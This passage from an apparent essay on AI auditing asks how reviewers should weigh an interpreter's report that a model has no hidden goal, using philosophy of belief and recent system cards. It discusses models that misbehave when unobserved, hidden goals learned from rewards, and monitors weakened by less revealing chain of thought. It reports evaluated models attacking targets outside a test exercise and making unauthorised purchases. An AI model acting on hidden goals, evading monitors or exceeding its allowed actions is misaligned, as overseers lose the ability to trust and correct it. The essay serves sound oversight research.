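Kane and colleagues' method, partial training, might help because it works differently from questioning a model or reading its activations. They built five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten standard ways of drawing out hidden behaviour produced the misbehaviour no more often in these models than in harmless versions. Partial training distinguished the two groups without using the prompt that set off the misbehaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared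 partial training with other methods in a realistic audit, and the engineers would still have to guess which behaviour to train for.

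## What the reviewer may accept, and how to state it

The reviewer has a range of probabilities, but the people she advises want to know whether the model may go into use. She could accept the interpreter's report in several ways. She might believe that the target model has no hidden goal. She might treat that claim as settled while she decides something else, such as which tests to run next. Or she might let the model do work that would go badly if the claim were false.

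### Belief, acceptance and reliance

In *Belief and Acceptance* (1989), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. In his account, belief is a disposition to feel that a claim is true when the question comes up. It comes in degrees, and people can't start or stop believing at will. Acceptance is a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to think or do in a particular context. People choose whether to accept a claim, and acceptance doesn't come in degrees.

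In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should state what its members believe or what they accept. Suppose a judge tells the jurors to ignore a confession the police obtained illegally. They can't stop believing it on command, but they can leave it out of their reasoning. The reviewer's advice is like a verdict because other people can examine her premises but not how confident she feels.

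A person can also accept what she doesn't believe. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston describes a general who must position his troops with too little information from his scouts about where the enemy is. He bases his plan on the most likely possibility without believing it. Engineers may even accept a claim they think is false. For example, they could be almost sure that a model has no hidden goal, yet assume that it has one when they decide which files it may open.

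On Cohen's account, accepting premises, unlike believing them, commits a person to whatever she can see follows from them. Suppose a company accepted all 886 clean reports from the earlier example of 1,000 models. It would then have to accept that none of the 886 models has a hidden goal, although about four of them probably do. If the models are independent, the chance that none does is only about 2%. Someone who is highly confident in each report, but doesn't accept them all, can still be nearly certain that at least one is wrong. The company should therefore accept a report only for purposes where a few errors would do little harm, such as deciding which models to examine first.

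Reliance is different again. A person relies on a claim when her plans would go wrong if it were false, whether or not she believes it. A hiker fleeing a forest fire may reasonably cross a footbridge that she thinks has only an even chance of holding. She relies on the bridge without believing that it is sound.

The reviewer can likewise be justified in one of these attitudes but not another. With a base rate of 2% for hidden goals, she may be justified in being more than 98% sure that the target has none, but not in letting it order a hospital's drugs unsupervised. Even if she thought a hidden goal was as likely as not, she could still approve a trial whose worst outcome was a wasted afternoon.

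### The reader as part of the process

In Durán and Formanek's formula, reliability is a property of the computer process. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that a computer process doesn't produce a belief by itself. Someone has to read the output and interpret it using what she knows, so the process that must be reliable includes her.

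Their example is a rescue robot from the KIARA research project. A police officer might steer it through a suspected bomb laboratory while it measures radiation. AI software helps the robot recognise objects and open doors. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to that software, and the officer can't check their work. When the screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door. A developer who knows the software's limits will be more cautious.

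An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the robot labels 100 objects "door, 100%" and 90 of them are doors. If a novice believes every label, he is right 90% of the time. An expert knows that the software confuses doors with tall cupboards, so she withholds judgement on the 12 objects that might be cupboards, 9 of which are not doors. She believes the other 88 labels, and 87 of those are correct, so she is right about almost 99% of the labels she believes.

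Schmidt and Blatt can accept the objection that the robot is equally reliable for both users and the expert is just better at using it, because they distinguish the reliability of the computer alone from the reliability of the computer and its reader together. They require the second kind for justified belief, and the reviewer should too. Her 80% and 10% figures describe only the interpreter. Nobody has measured how often reviewers who read its reports reach true conclusions.

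The developers of an interpreter could give several reviewers its reports on models with planted goals and count the reviewers' false conclusions. Treutlein and colleagues similarly scored Bowman's verdicts as well as the automated agent's in their sabotage audit. A novice might do worse than the interpreter if she read "no hidden goal" as "safe".

The robot's radiation map presents the same danger. It is designed to show radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. Gamma rays may also overlap with alpha or beta rays that the map doesn't show. An officer who doesn't know this may send people into an area that looks clear on the map instead of treating it as unexplored.

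### Certifiers

Most people who depend on a computer system can't acquire an expert's knowledge of it. Schmidt and Blatt think these people must rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards under the scrutiny of other experts. Durán and Formanek had listed expert knowledge as a source of reliability, but they focused on individual experts, and outsiders find it hard to choose between them.

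Certifiers would need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model. It lists the system's main elements, how they interact, the problems developers expect in use, and what the developers have done about those problems. For the robot, certifiers would also check whether training had taught officers the map's limits.

Someone who certified an AI interpreter could answer for its tests, which would meet part of Koskinen's demand for accountability. But there are no recognised standards for certifying one. A certifier could confirm that the developers ran their tests as described, that the labels matched the training logs and that reviewers understood the reports, but not that the interpreter finds goals nobody planted, because nobody knows how to test that. If the certifier wrote only "reliable", readers would probably assume that the certificate covered such goals.

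### Whether higher stakes raise the standard

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. Their claim depends on pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical matters can affect whether a belief is justified or amounts to knowledge.

The usual argument for that view uses a story about a bank. A driver wants to deposit a cheque on Friday, sees a long queue, and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost her a small fine, most of us would say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many of us would say she doesn't know until she has checked the opening hours, even though her memory is just as good as in the first case.

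Epistemic purists, who reject encroachment, can say that her evidence supports the same belief in both cases but that she has more reason to check in the second. This simpler explanation accounts for much of the reviewer's case. If releasing a model with a hidden goal would be k times as bad as holding back a harmless one, she should release the model only if the odds of a hidden goal are below 1 to k.

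At a base rate of 2%, those odds are 1 to 49 before the report. A clean report lowers them to about 1 to 220 if the interpreter's sensitivity is 80%, but only to 1 to 63 if it is 30%. The report therefore changes her decision only if k is between 49 and 220 at 80% sensitivity, or between 49 and 63 at 30%. For a model that drafts party invitations, k might be 10, and she could release it without any report. For one that controls a power station, the probability would be the same, but the higher stakes might put k at 10,000, and a clean report from this interpreter would not be enough.

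Anyone who calls a process simply "reliable" needs a cutoff, which Goldman left vague. One advantage of encroachment is that it offers a principled way to set that cutoff, based on the stakes. But it also implies that the reviewer could become justified in believing that the target has no hidden goal by learning that it will only draft invitations. This is hard to accept, since learning that gives her no evidence about what is inside the model.

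Purism also suits written reports better, because one report may reach readers with different stakes, such as a party planner and a power company. If reliability depended on the stakes, "this interpreter is reliable" could be true for one reader and false for the other. The reviewer can avoid this problem by giving the error rates, so that each reader can judge whether they are low enough for her purposes.

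Schmidt and Blatt make a stronger point when they say that higher stakes call for a more thorough justification. A purist can accept this as a duty to investigate further. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) separate the two questions in a similar way in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They argue that some uses of machine learning need moral justification, which reliability doesn't provide and which requires sound human procedures around the machine's outputs.

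### How developers report such findings

When developers release a large language model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. AI systems now supply much of the evidence in these cards about how a model tends to behave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation of the model's use by OpenAI staff. The company took 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its programming tool, and had both Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new final turn for each. Another AI system imitated the responses of the software tools. An AI monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Level 4 is behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, so it is the level closest to a claim about the model's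 goals.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4. According to OpenAI, the monitor has given a level 4 flag only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. Those tests show that it can flag at level 4, but how much evidence the lack of level 4 flags provides depends on how often the monitor would miss a real plan.

The comparison at level 3 also has a weakness, because OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. Suppose, to use invented percentages, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, and raised no false alarms. The true totals would then be almost the same, about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. Other evidence does favour Astra. In simulated workplaces, for example, it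 produced unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

OpenAI tests AI monitors against known answers and summarises the results with a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. The reviewer's interpreter would score 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and a program that always printed "no hidden goal" would score 0. This is a better summary than accuracy, but an interpreter with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would also score 0.72, so a reader still needs both rates. The tests cover particular behaviours, such as whether a hint influenced an answer, not goals in general. In one test, OpenAI's staff also read some of the monitor's apparent misses and found that most came from disagreements between the monitor and the grader that supplied the answers.

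Another AI system read Astra's chain of thought to judge whether Astra had behaved well in a test because it was thinking about oversight. OpenAI warns that this judgement is "necessarily not causal", because it depends on interpreting what the model wrote.

Outside evaluators also tested Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute put it in simulated hacking exercises, where it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Any statement about this tendency has to include the instructions. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra so often mentioned being tested. A certifier should be equally willing to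 say that its tests can't settle a question.

Some of the conclusions follow this evidence more closely than others. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states plainly that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", although it admits that Astra is harder to monitor. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The overview says only that OpenAI has "not seen evidence" that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text. In one place, the card makes the stronger claim that the evaluations indicate Astra "is not able" to do this. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary published on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim and several others unjustified.

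Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. In such audits, AI systems put a model through many staged situations and score the transcripts. The card's wording is good because it names the instrument. The card also concludes that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a negative claim, like the reviewer's, so its weight depends on which properties the assessment would have detected.

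In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's overall verdict on alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. Readers can't attach a number to such a phrase. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" risk to "very low", to match a later section. Few readers could have said how much lower a chance of harm the new wording implied.

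Who did the checking also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. Claude may catch mistakes in the text, but it could share the blind spots of the systems that supplied the evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about evaluators that come largely from one model family. Its author praises the card's honesty about its limits but thinks some verdicts are still stated more confidently than the methods warrant.

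### The reviewer's decision

Suppose the reviewer now has the target's training records. The records show that the target learned from both documents and rewards, and that it could have earned extra reward by pursuing outcomes its developers didn't intend. A log shows that the target's activations reached the interpreter. Nobody outside the company has repeated the tests.

On these facts, the reviewer should treat the report as a lead and not accept "no hidden goal" as a premise for release. In tests, the interpreter was weak at finding goals learned from rewards, so engineers should spend their remaining time looking for goals the model could have learned that way, starting with outcomes that could have earned it extra reward. If the company wants a supervised trial in the meantime, it has to rely on the supervision to justify it, because at 30% sensitivity the report barely changes the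 odds that the model has a hidden goal.

The reviewer could accept the report for a limited purpose if the evidence were better. Engineers might plant goals in copies of the target model, some through documents and some through rewards, and find that the interpreter flagged about 80% of each kind. Outsiders would have to confirm this, and the false-alarm rate would have to stay near 10% on copies given harmless sham training. The reviewer could then accept, for a supervised trial, that the target has no goal of the kinds tested. She should withdraw that acceptance if the developers retrained the model or anyone found a goal the interpreter missed. She would need a separate argument before letting the model work unsupervised.

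The reviewer would have to disregard the report entirely if there were no evidence that the interpreter had examined the right model, if it reported "no hidden goal" even when engineers fed it random numbers, or if the target's developers had kept adjusting the model until the interpreter's warnings stopped. She would then return to her initial probability and look for other evidence.

Whatever she decides, someone will probably want to summarise the finding in one sentence. An overclaimed version would be:

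> An AI audit has confirmed that the model has no hidden goals.

"Confirmed" suggests that someone checked the answer, and "no hidden goals" covers kinds of goal on which nobody has tested the interpreter. She could defend this instead:

> The interpreter raised no warning about this model, but in its developers' tests it missed 20% of models that had learned a planted goal from documents and 70% of those that had learned one from rewards.

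A reader who doesn't know the term "sensitivity" can see from this sentence that the interpreter would probably not have reported a hidden goal even if the model had learned one from rewards.
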